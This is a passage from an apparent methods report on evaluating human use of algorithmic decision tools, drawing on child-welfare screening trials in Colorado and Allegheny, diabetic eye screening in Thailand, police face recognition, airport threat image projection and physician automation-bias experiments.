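But a score of 8 meant a chance of removal below 5%, which a team could have treated as a modest reason to screen the report out, not as a sign that the case "could go either way". The developers had set the scale by ranking reports across greater Denver, with 5% of them at each score, so the midpoint was far from a 50% risk. Predicted risk changed only moderately in the middle of the scale, though, so it may have been sensible to ignore the difference between a 9 and an 11. The test's second question would help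 to distinguish caseworkers who knew this from those who thought 10 meant even odds.

Caseworkers gave three kinds of reason for disagreeing with a score. Some said that it relied too heavily on the past. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Others thought that the model gave too much weight to particular risk factors, especially alcohol. The third complaint was that it lacked context. Caseworkers defended four decisions to screen out by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or that someone had referred a parent to a counsellor.

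Some of these reasons were sound. The model's inputs did not include what that day's caller had described, so a low score was no reason to dismiss a new injury. Others were guesses. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a single drunk-driving charge, but the model did not count such charges. An observer who knows how the model works can sort the reasons into true, false and unverifiable, which the caseworkers could not do.

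Even the true reasons caseworkers gave may not have driven their decisions. If reliance on old records makes a score unreliable, it does so whether or not the team agrees with the score. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that matched the team's view, which suggests that caseworkers often decided first and looked for a fault afterwards.

A high score changed the outcome in two cases. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details, but a score of 16 made them take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

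Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between a report's score and whether it led to an investigation (logit coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large association. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, so between a score of 1 and a score of 20 the odds of an investigation could fall by about 85% or triple. Even a clear association would not have proved that the scores influenced decisions, just as a high agreement rate does not. The before-and-after record of each discussion is better evidence that the scores rarely changed minds.

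Caseworkers complained about individual scores, but Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. Teams opened the score when the procedure required it, and nobody treated the tool as a threat to their professional authority. The researchers suggest that this may be because the county had only recently introduced it, or because caseworkers had short tenure and a weak position compared with groups such as parole board members.

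Staff may have hidden their objections from the camera. They knew that researchers would study the recordings, and one remarked, "this is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues reply that caseworkers did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal lives. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who chat freely can still take care to open a score that their employer wants them to use.

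The county could check whether filming affected the teams, because each meeting's start time, end time and decisions were also recorded under the trial's protocol. If filmed teams took longer than unfilmed ones, or investigated more families, the camera probably affected them. With a log of who opened the score, the county could also see whether unfilmed teams skipped it.

### What the trial and typed notes add

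The two changed decisions in the 41 meetings could be due to chance. Those meetings were part of a trial that covered many more, and Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published its results in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, which is the same direction as the two changes in the transcripts. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) summarise an earlier version of the results and mention some change in investigation rates as well as the small time saving described earlier. They add that the trial was too small to detect effects on children because of COVID disruptions and the way it assigned cases.

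The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. The county drew its teams from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, and changed them daily. The same person could therefore see scores one day and join a team without them the next, where they could still use what they had learned from the scores about which families to worry about.

Grimon and Mills ran their own trial in another Colorado county, where teams typed notes during each discussion. The researchers planned to have teams copy the score into the case document to confirm that the teams had seen it, according to the plan published in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments. During the trial, teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

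Grimon and Mills analysed the notes with software that compares the meaning of sentences, and found that discussions differed when teams had the tool. Teams seemed to pay more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances, but did not mechanically follow the score. This suggests that a score can influence a decision by changing what people talk about, even if nobody reverses their opinion after seeing it. Counting changed decisions would miss this effect. In Douglas County the score arrived after the main discussion, too late to have much of this effect.

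Typed notes leave out things a recording would capture, such as hesitation, jokes and anything the typist thought unimportant. But they exist for far more cases, and staff write them whether or not researchers are present. An agency could film a few dozen meetings to learn how people use the score, then search the notes from other meetings for signs of the same behaviour.

### Watching the work on site

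In site observation, an observer spends whole shifts, including busy ones, with staff. The observer records what output appears, what the user does next, what interrupts them and who has to deal with the consequences. When the work allows, the observer also asks staff about puzzling moments. This can reveal problems that no one would think to put in a questionnaire. It reveals little about users' private interpretations, since a nurse who accepts a result because she agrees with it looks the same as one who accepts it because she is tired.

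The best-known example is a study of Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses across 11 clinics in Thailand. Before the system arrived, nurses took the photographs and typically emailed them in batches to an eye specialist, who answered within one or two weeks. Most nurses felt able to spot disease but could not judge its severity.

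Some nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings. These nurses hoped to use the system's results as proof of what they already knew. The designers may not have planned for the output to be taken this way. A nurse who wants support for her own reading may welcome results that agree with it and dispute any that don't, much as the Colorado caseworkers did.

The more serious trouble came from an output that everybody understood, the rejection of photographs that fell below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the study. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. A patient without a car could lose a day of work as a result, just as they could after a positive result, even though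 a rejected photograph was no sign of disease.

Nurses sometimes believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections delayed other patients, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten people in its first two hours. A comprehension test would not have revealed any of this, because the nurses could have answered every question about the word "ungradable" correctly.

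Accuracy figures from the same programme barely reflect these difficulties. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020, reports that the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The study's referral figure of 31.5% combines patients who had signs of disease, had poor vision or had photographs the system could not grade. Two years after the fieldwork was published, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that there were still no validated solutions for slow internet or for problems with cameras and their operators.

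Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied the London police's trials of live face recognition in a 2019 report. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sent possible matches as alerts to officers in a control room, who looked at each one before deciding whether colleagues should stop the person. An alert means only that two faces look alike, so it matters whether officers treat it as a lead or as an identification.

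Fussey and Murray attended six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trial deployments of live facial recognition and analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, eight of whom had been correctly matched. Nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because police did not check those people's identities. Fussey and Murray concluded that officers tended to presume they should intervene when the system produced a match. The Metropolitan Police nevertheless moved from trials to operational use in 2020.

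Officers may well have been more careful with two academics nearby. A longer stay helps, because people find it hard to change how they act for months. In work described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers spent two years at a child-welfare agency, observing meetings and talking to caseworkers. Researchers can also check system logs. If officers reject 38% of alerts while academics are watching and 10% in other weeks, the visits have probably changed their behaviour.

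All these studies cover few places. Studying eleven Thai clinics or one wealthy Colorado suburb can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is. Once observers have found a problem, other sites can often count it from their own records. Ungradable photographs, for example, are easy to count. MDedge, a medical news service, reports on an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a photographer trained to take eye images. Training is a likely explanation, but the clinics may also have differed in other ways, such as their patients or cameras. A clinic could test the effect of training by giving its assistants the same training and counting the ungradable photographs again.

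## Checking override records and whether users catch wrong outputs

To find out whether staff override a tool in the right cases, an agency needs a full record of each decision and some way of knowing which outputs were wrong. A case-management system can record every case, not just the few dozen that observers can watch.

### What to record

| For each case, record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The output exactly as the user saw it, with the time and model version | A score recalculated later may differ from the one on the screen |
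| The user's provisional decision, if they make one before seeing the output | Without it, nobody can tell whether the user changed their mind |
| The final decision, who made it and whether they had a choice | Law or policy settles some cases whatever the score |
| The time between opening the file and signing | Very short times suggest unread files |
| The reason for any departure from the output | A colleague can compare it with the file |
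| What happened later, with dates | It may reveal which decisions were mistakes |

The displayed output is worth recording, though it is easy to leave out because it seems possible to recalculate later. After Allegheny's display fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could work out which scores the tool should have shown, but they could not reproduce the fault. If the county had kept only the correct scores, nobody could have identified the screeners who saw wrong ones. The inputs are also worth keeping, because they can change as a case develops. A different adult may become the suspected perpetrator, for example, so a recalculated score can differ from the original even when the software worked properly.

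Reasons for an override are most useful when somebody can check them, as with "the family already has a social worker". A reason such as "professional judgment" is hard to check because it could explain any override. A short list of reasons makes counting easier, but busy staff may pick whatever is at the top, so the form should also have room for a sentence in their own words.

### Breaking the overrides down

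A single override rate combines decisions that start an investigation with decisions that prevent one. In Allegheny's first 17 months with the tool, screeners investigated about 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores and dismissed 34% of those labelled "mandatory". An agency should therefore count overrides separately for each direction and each band of scores.

Comparing users is harder because different shifts may get different calls. Comparisons are fairest where cases reach staff more or less at random. Override rates also vary by chance when the numbers are small. A screener who sees 20 recommendations a month and overrides 10% in the long run will have no overrides in about one month in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A manager would probably learn little by asking her to explain such a month.

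Breaking down overrides by the group of people being judged can reveal unequal treatment that the total hides. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. A table of overrides by judge would help reveal the difference between counties. Finding the difference by race requires comparing black and white defendants with the same rating, since groups with different scores would have different override rates even if judges treated everyone alike.

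An agency can't break down its override records by score, screener and group all at once. With 20 scores, 30 screeners and two groups, there are 1,200 combinations, and most will have few or no records after a month. It's usually better to group scores into wide bands and use six months of records.

### Why no override rate is good in itself

Suppose two offices each use the same tool for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. In each office, the tool's recommendation is right in 800 cases and wrong in 200, and users override it 160 times.

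| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap | Mistaken final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 672 of 800 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 0 points | 296 |
| South office | 760 of 800 (95%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 55 points | 120 |

Staff at North and South both override 16% of the tool's recommendations. North's staff follow wrong recommendations at the same rate as right ones, so their overrides are no better than random. They make 296 mistakes (128 right recommendations overridden and 168 wrong ones followed), more than the 200 the tool would have made alone. South's staff override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and make only 120 mistakes.

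Even a large gap between the two rates doesn't guarantee that overrides help. If the tool improved until only 20 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and South's staff kept the same two rates, they would correct 12 mistakes and introduce 49. The harm caused by each kind of mistake matters too. Forty-nine unnecessary visits might be justified if overrides also found 12 children in danger, but few people would accept missing 49 children in danger to avoid 12 unnecessary visits.

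Recording provisional decisions also lets an agency examine only the cases where the output could have changed the result. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 (65%).

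The physicians also rated whether the sources supported the model's answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small and the questions came from test collections, but the results suggest that an agency should look separately at wrong outputs that come with convincing evidence.

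The rate of automation bias can look too low if it counts assessments in which the bias could not have caused an error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded medical experts' first estimates in a pathology task and then showed them advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides of a clinical threshold to agree with the advice 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The study reports automation bias of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so no harmful switch was possible. Excluding them would give a higher rate.

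All these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong, which is difficult when the output is a prediction. If a model gives each of 100 families a 20% risk and the authorities later remove children from 20 of them, the prediction was accurate for the group, and no single score was a mistake. But a score is clearly wrong if a fault makes it differ from what the model should have calculated.

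### Allegheny's display fault

Allegheny's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for inputs such as a family's history with the child-welfare system, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues afterwards recalculated the correct scores from the records and compared them with the displayed scores. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were connected to open investigations, leaving 11,802 referrals.

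Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. When a score was too low, screeners often sent the referral for investigation anyway. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services and only 15% of the second. Investigators don't see the score, so their findings are a fairly independent check on the screeners, but those findings exist only for families the screeners sent for investigation.

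Screeners were also less likely to investigate when a "mandatory" label was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 57% of the families who should not have had the label and 66% of all families who had it. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher. The gap was therefore at least 9 points, well short of South's 55. Below the top band, screeners showed no such clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

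Perhaps the most surprising result is that, among families who should have had the label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The screeners may not have noticed any of the errors. They had heard the call and could look up the family's true history in the county's data system, so a screener who relied on those and barely glanced at the score would have produced much the same pattern. The evidence that wrong scores did limited damage is stronger than the evidence that staff detected them.

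This reading also makes it hard to explain why investigations of top-band families rose after the launch. The rise suggests that something about the tool changed decisions, but if a wrongly low score made no difference to these families, the score on the screen can't easily account for it. Screeners may have learned which parts of a family's history the model counted and begun to check them more carefully, but that is a guess the study could not test.

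The fault also didn't affect families at random. A wrongly returned zero could change the score only of a family whose true count was above zero, so the families with wrong scores had more in their records than others with the same displayed score, and screeners could see the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary those circumstances, or remove screeners' access to the data system to measure how much it helped. Their screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

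### Screeners' departures and racial disparity

Screeners may depart from a score because they catch a computing error or because they disagree with a score that the model calculated correctly. Such disagreements can widen or narrow differences between groups. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied this in 2022 by comparing Allegheny's actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county sent them better data in April that year, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

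| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the tool (Black / white children) | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
| Investigated by staff with the tool (Black / white children) | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Tool alone would have investigated (Black / white children) | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

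On the corrected data, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while staff using it produced a gap of 7.1 points. Some of that difference could come from the cut-off, because "the tool alone" meant investigating every child the researchers classed as high risk, which is more children than staff investigated. But a stricter rule would not necessarily have closed the gap. Investigating only the "mandatory" group would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

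Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparity. The gap was smaller than it would have been under a fully automatic system, which the county never ran, but it had changed little from before the tool arrived, when it was already down to 7.8 points. Screeners mostly prevented the tool from widening the gap. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because nobody knows how many children in each group needed a visit.

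The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also point out that investigations affect the outcomes used to measure accuracy, and that workers were not trying to predict those outcomes.

The corrections were routine. The county supplied a more reliable identifier for each child and a better marker for families with open cases, and the researchers dropped truancy-court referrals and people who weren't children. These changes cut the number of children in the period after the launch from 51,750 to 35,697, and an apparent rise of roughly 10 points in investigations disappeared. An agency can avoid much of this trouble by logging from the start whether staff had a real choice in each case.

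### Inserting test cases

A fault like Allegheny's happens without warning and affects real families. To test whether staff catch wrong outputs, an agency can instead place a case with a known answer in the queue, record the user's decision and remove the case before anyone acts on it.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife with the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records the answer and gives feedback. The Department for Transport's *threat image projection library software* lists the fictional threats approved for British equipment. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports under EU rules send officers who detect too few of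 the images for extra training, and let them return only after they pass a test. At the European airport in the study, officers detected 88% of the projected images.

These tests measure whether officers find something in an image. Testing whether people catch a wrong recommendation takes a slightly different procedure:

1. Staff who don't handle live cases write test files from closed ones, changing enough details that nobody can recognise the people.
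2. They attach a correct output to some files and a wrong one to others. A wrong one might be a low score that ignores two earlier removals described in the file.
3. The system adds the files to the queue at random times.
4. After the user decides, the system blocks any letter, payment or visit, and tells the user that the case was a test.
5. The agency compares how often users followed the correct and the wrong outputs.

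The files with correct outputs are essential. Without them, a user who overrides everything would get full marks.

Such a test can take weeks. An office that makes 80 decisions a day and adds two test cases each day, one with a wrong output and one with a correct output, would need 50 working days to collect 50 of each. If staff caught 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but far too imprecise to rank individual employees.

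The procedure suits work that people do from a file, such as assessing benefit claims. It would work poorly for a child-protection hotline because somebody would have to play the caller, and a worried screener might call the police before the system could stop her.

### Giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can plant errors more freely when no real person's treatment depends on the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written test cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. The other half got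 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Those who got only unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who got some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

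The average also includes three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, it was about 28 points in each.

The paper attributes this loss to automation bias, but the trial's design can't separate two possible causes. Physicians given wrong advice may have followed it against the evidence, or they may have lacked the help that good advice gave the other group. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much each contributed. The trial does show that the quality of the advice still affected physicians who had 20 hours of training.

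A similar trial can test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases, three of which came with wrong recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and this half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

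Rates from such experiments don't transfer directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, and inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But in a clinic, a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon become known as unreliable. Where errors are rarer, users may have less reason to distrust the tool but also less practice at catching its mistakes.

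### Ethical limits and tests that users recognise

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised field trial of wrong scores in child protection would not be ethically feasible. Inserted test cases avoid that problem only if the agency removes every one. It should rehearse the removal, count the test files in and out each day, and keep them out of the data it uses to retrain the model. Two ten-minute tests a day would also make somebody in the queue wait longer, so an office with a backlog of urgent cases should probably run them in a training session instead.

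Staff deserve to know that tests take place, even if they don't know when, and what managers will do with the results. If staff are punished for missing an error, their safest response is to override more outputs, right or wrong, which would improve the catch rate but make real decisions worse. It is better to use the results to judge the tool and its display, at least until there are enough results to judge an individual fairly.

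Users may also learn what a test looks like. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport officers rate how realistic 600 projected images looked. After correction for sampling, 34% were unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images of loose items in a tray were unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for images of a bag or suitcase. Because unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, the researchers expect the tests to overstate how many real threats officers would find. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, since those who score higher also do better in certification tests.

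In an office, staff might recognize a test file by an old date, a disconnected phone number or a family with no other trace in the system. An agency can write new files regularly and compare how long staff spend on tests and on similar real cases. It can also wait until the end of a shift to reveal the tests, and first ask staff which cases they thought were tests. If they pick out the planted files much more often than chance would predict, the catch rate is weak evidence of how often they catch wrong outputs in ordinary work.

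Even a perfectly disguised test may change how staff work. Airports use projected threats partly because people miss things they rarely see, and frequent fictional threats keep officers attentive. Staff who know that some outputs are deliberately wrong may likewise read the others more carefully. This helps while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate after an office stops running them.

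## Randomising which cases or staff get the output

Override records and planted test cases show how staff handle the outputs they see, but not what they would have decided without them. Comparing decisions before and after a launch gives only a rough answer, because staff, budgets and the mix of cases change too. Randomising which cases come with the output avoids this problem, because the cases with and without it will be alike on average in everything else. A large enough difference in decisions between the two groups is then probably due to the output.

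### How to run the trial

The agency first runs the tool in the background on every case, including those whose output nobody will see. It stores the hidden scores so that it can later compare cases with the same score. Among families who scored 18, for example, it can compare those whose screeners saw the score with those whose screeners didn't.

Software randomly assigns each case to have the tool's output shown or hidden, and saves the assignment before anyone opens the file. Apart from the output, the screen and the procedure should be the same in both groups. Otherwise the trial might measure the effect of an extra meeting or a longer form.

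Staff decide as usual. The system records whether they opened the output, what they decided and how long they took. The agency follows every case for the same period, preferably using records that the decision-makers don't write.

The agency should compare the groups as the software assigned them, even if staff never opened some of the outputs. Dropping the cases with unopened outputs would bias the comparison, since staff may skip the output in the easiest cases. The agency can estimate the effect of seeing the output by dividing the overall difference between the groups by the share of outputs opened. If making a score available cuts injuries by 3 per 100 children and staff open 75% of scores, the reduction in cases where they opened the score is about 4 per 100, assuming unopened scores had no effect.

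Before the results come in, the agency should also write down which outcomes it will compare and for which cases. Choosing afterwards makes it too easy to find something that improved.

### Cases, staff or offices

Randomising by case needs the fewest cases. Every member of staff handles cases with and without the output, so a strict screener is equally strict in both groups. It works with a single decision-maker, as in a trial of bail decisions by one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The drawback is contamination, meaning that the output affects cases in the group without it. Staff can apply what they learned from earlier scores to cases without one, as they could in Douglas County. This usually makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

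Repeat cases are another difficulty. In the Douglas County trial, teams were randomly chosen each day to see scores, so a family reported twice could meet a team with scores the first time and a team without them the second. Half of the families reported twice would end up in both groups. This has little effect on a study of what teams decide on the day, but it makes it harder to compare how the children in each group are doing a year later.

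Randomising by decision-maker stops people from carrying what they learned from one case into the next, though colleagues at neighbouring desks still talk. It also makes each case worth less. Forty staff with 100 cases each provide 4,000 decisions, but one person's decisions resemble each other, and a strict screener assigned to the tool makes the whole tool group look stricter. To find out what the cases are worth, divide their number by

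1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between people. If *ρ* is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the 4,000 cases are worth about 670 independent ones.

Collecting more cases from the same 40 people barely helps. With 200 cases each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, their 8,000 decisions provide as much information as about 730 independent ones, and however long the trial runs, that figure can never exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800. Recruiting another 40 people and having all 80 decide 100 cases each would raise it to about 1,340 with the same total number of decisions.

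Randomising by office reduces contamination further and suits a tool that changes how a whole office works, but each case then provides less information. If the 4,000 cases come from eight offices with 500 each, and *ρ* for offices is only 0.02, they provide about as much information as 360 independent cases. There are also only 70 ways to choose four offices out of eight. Even if all four offices with the tool did better than all four without it, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time.

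The last column of this table gives the smallest change from a 30% investigation rate that each design would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

| Unit | Likely contamination | Worth of 4,000 cases | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Staff apply what they learned from earlier scores | 4,000 | 4 points |
| Decision-maker (40) | Colleagues discuss scores | 670 | 10 points |
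| Office (8) | Staff or managers move between offices | 360 | 14 points or more |

For most agencies with a single office, randomising by case or family is probably the only design that could detect a realistic effect. They can then check for contamination by testing whether decisions on cases without the output change as staff gain experience with the tool.

### Who saw what in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills randomised by household in their trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The sample included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Siblings shared an assignment, so the clustering formula applies here too, but the clusters were small, averaging 1.7 children. If siblings' outcomes had a correlation of 0.4, for example, the sample would give about the same precision as 3,700 independent children.

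Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read out the allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, entered the referral number in the tool. For families in the tool group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score in the household most prominent. It also charted how often children with each score entered foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20. For the other families, it showed no score. The team then talked until everyone agreed.

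Teams therefore saw the score before most of the discussion, whereas teams in Douglas County had already formed a view when they saw it. The investigators who visited families did not have the tool.

A family that was reported again was meant to stay in its original group, which mattered because the average child appeared on 2.19 referrals during the trial. The tool's developers ran the assignment software, which was supposed to assign children to their mother's group. In the first five months it overwrote some assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children.

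The repair in March 2021 caused a new fault. The software began assigning children without a recorded mother one at a time, then put all the siblings in the tool group if any one of them was assigned to it. Three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of staying in the group without scores, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing these children only with others from sibling groups of the same size, among whom the assignment was still random. This correction is sound, but a trial run of the software on the previous year's referrals would probably have exposed both faults.

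### Effects on investigations

Whether or not teams could see the score, they investigated about 30% of children. The estimated difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the tool could have raised or lowered the rate by about 4 points without the trial detecting it. Teams with the tool also did not investigate more of the children with high scores than teams without it.

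An earlier draft had reported the stranger result that teams that saw the scores became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills explain in the 2025 version that this result was small, only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and disappeared when they excluded 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool. Excluding these children is reasonable, since the trial could not show the effect of scores in meetings where nobody looked at them. *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* had also reported preliminary results halfway through the trial. Results from an unfinished trial can easily change, so an agency should be slow to alter its procedures because of them.

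Race is the only characteristic for which the tool seems to have changed who was investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of other children. With the tool, the figures were about 32% and 30%. Among children with higher scores, the tool made almost no difference for either group.

That would be a remarkable improvement if it held up, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group compared had 23. The trial's pre-registered analysis, which used the full 20-point score instead of splitting children at the median, gave a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant (−0.23, standard error 0.20). The estimate was also smaller and not statistically significant when Grimon and Mills added hospitals' records of race to the county's. All these estimates point towards a smaller gap,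 but a larger trial would be needed to confirm it.

### Fewer injuries, with wide uncertainty

The trial is best known for finding that child-injury admissions fell by 29%. This estimate comes from the first 2025 version, in which children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury admissions each and those in the tool group averaged 0.06 fewer. The 95% confidence interval is a fall of about 6% to 51%. The estimate covers the 3,431 children reported in the first year of the trial.

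In a later revision, Grimon and Mills use all 4,681 children and estimate a 21% fall in admissions (0.034 per child, p = 0.068). The 95% interval now runs from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 2%. A broader index of harm, which also counts emergency visits, avoidable visits and diagnoses of maltreatment, fell by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046), compared with 0.061 in the first version.

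Including the children who joined last probably dilutes the effect. They had little time to show a benefit, because the county gave every team full access to the scores when the trial ended in March 2022, and the hospital records stop that June. But the researchers had not planned to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year, and had not specified how to combine the hospital outcomes into an index, so the 21% figure is safer to quote. That is still a large effect for showing teams a score, and the evidence for it is moderate at best.

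Much of the improvement also came from a few children. In the first version, 1.6% of children in the group without the tool were in the worst 1% of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.5% of those in the group with it. Grimon and Mills estimate this difference at roughly 20 children. The typical child in the worst 1% had an emergency or similarly urgent hospital visit every three months, so a few families could noticeably change the average.

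### How outcomes could improve without staff following the score

Grimon and Mills think that the tool helped teams choose better which children to investigate within each band of scores. That could explain how it prevented injuries even if teams investigated the same share of children and did not favour those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history, so teams did not have to piece it together from the records and could think more about what the caller had just reported.

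They express this as a model. A team gets an impression *m* of a child's risk, equal to the true risk *r* plus random error *ε*. Knowing that impressions are unreliable, it settles on an estimate somewhere between the impression and the average risk *α*:

estimate = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, where *γ* = Var(*r*) / (Var(*r*) + Var(*ε*))

Suppose true risk and error both have a variance of 4, so that *γ* is 0.5. If the average risk is 4 and the team's impression of a child is 10, its estimate is 7. If the tool halves the variance of the error, *γ* rises to 0.67 and the estimate to 8. If the team's impression is 1 instead, the tool lowers the estimate from 2.5 to 2. Teams therefore act more on what is particular to each child and less on the average. This could explain the racial result if teams had been overestimating the average risk for Black children, because they would now rely on that average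 less.

The model assumes that the tool reduces error, so its results cannot be evidence that the tool did so. To test this, Grimon and Mills look at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Nobody visited these children, so if those in the tool group later came to less harm, teams with the tool must have been better at picking out the children who were safe. Harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower in the tool group, but the difference falls just short of the usual significance level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6% in the other group. This finding is more persuasive, because it comes from a different source than the hospital records and the investigators did not have the score.

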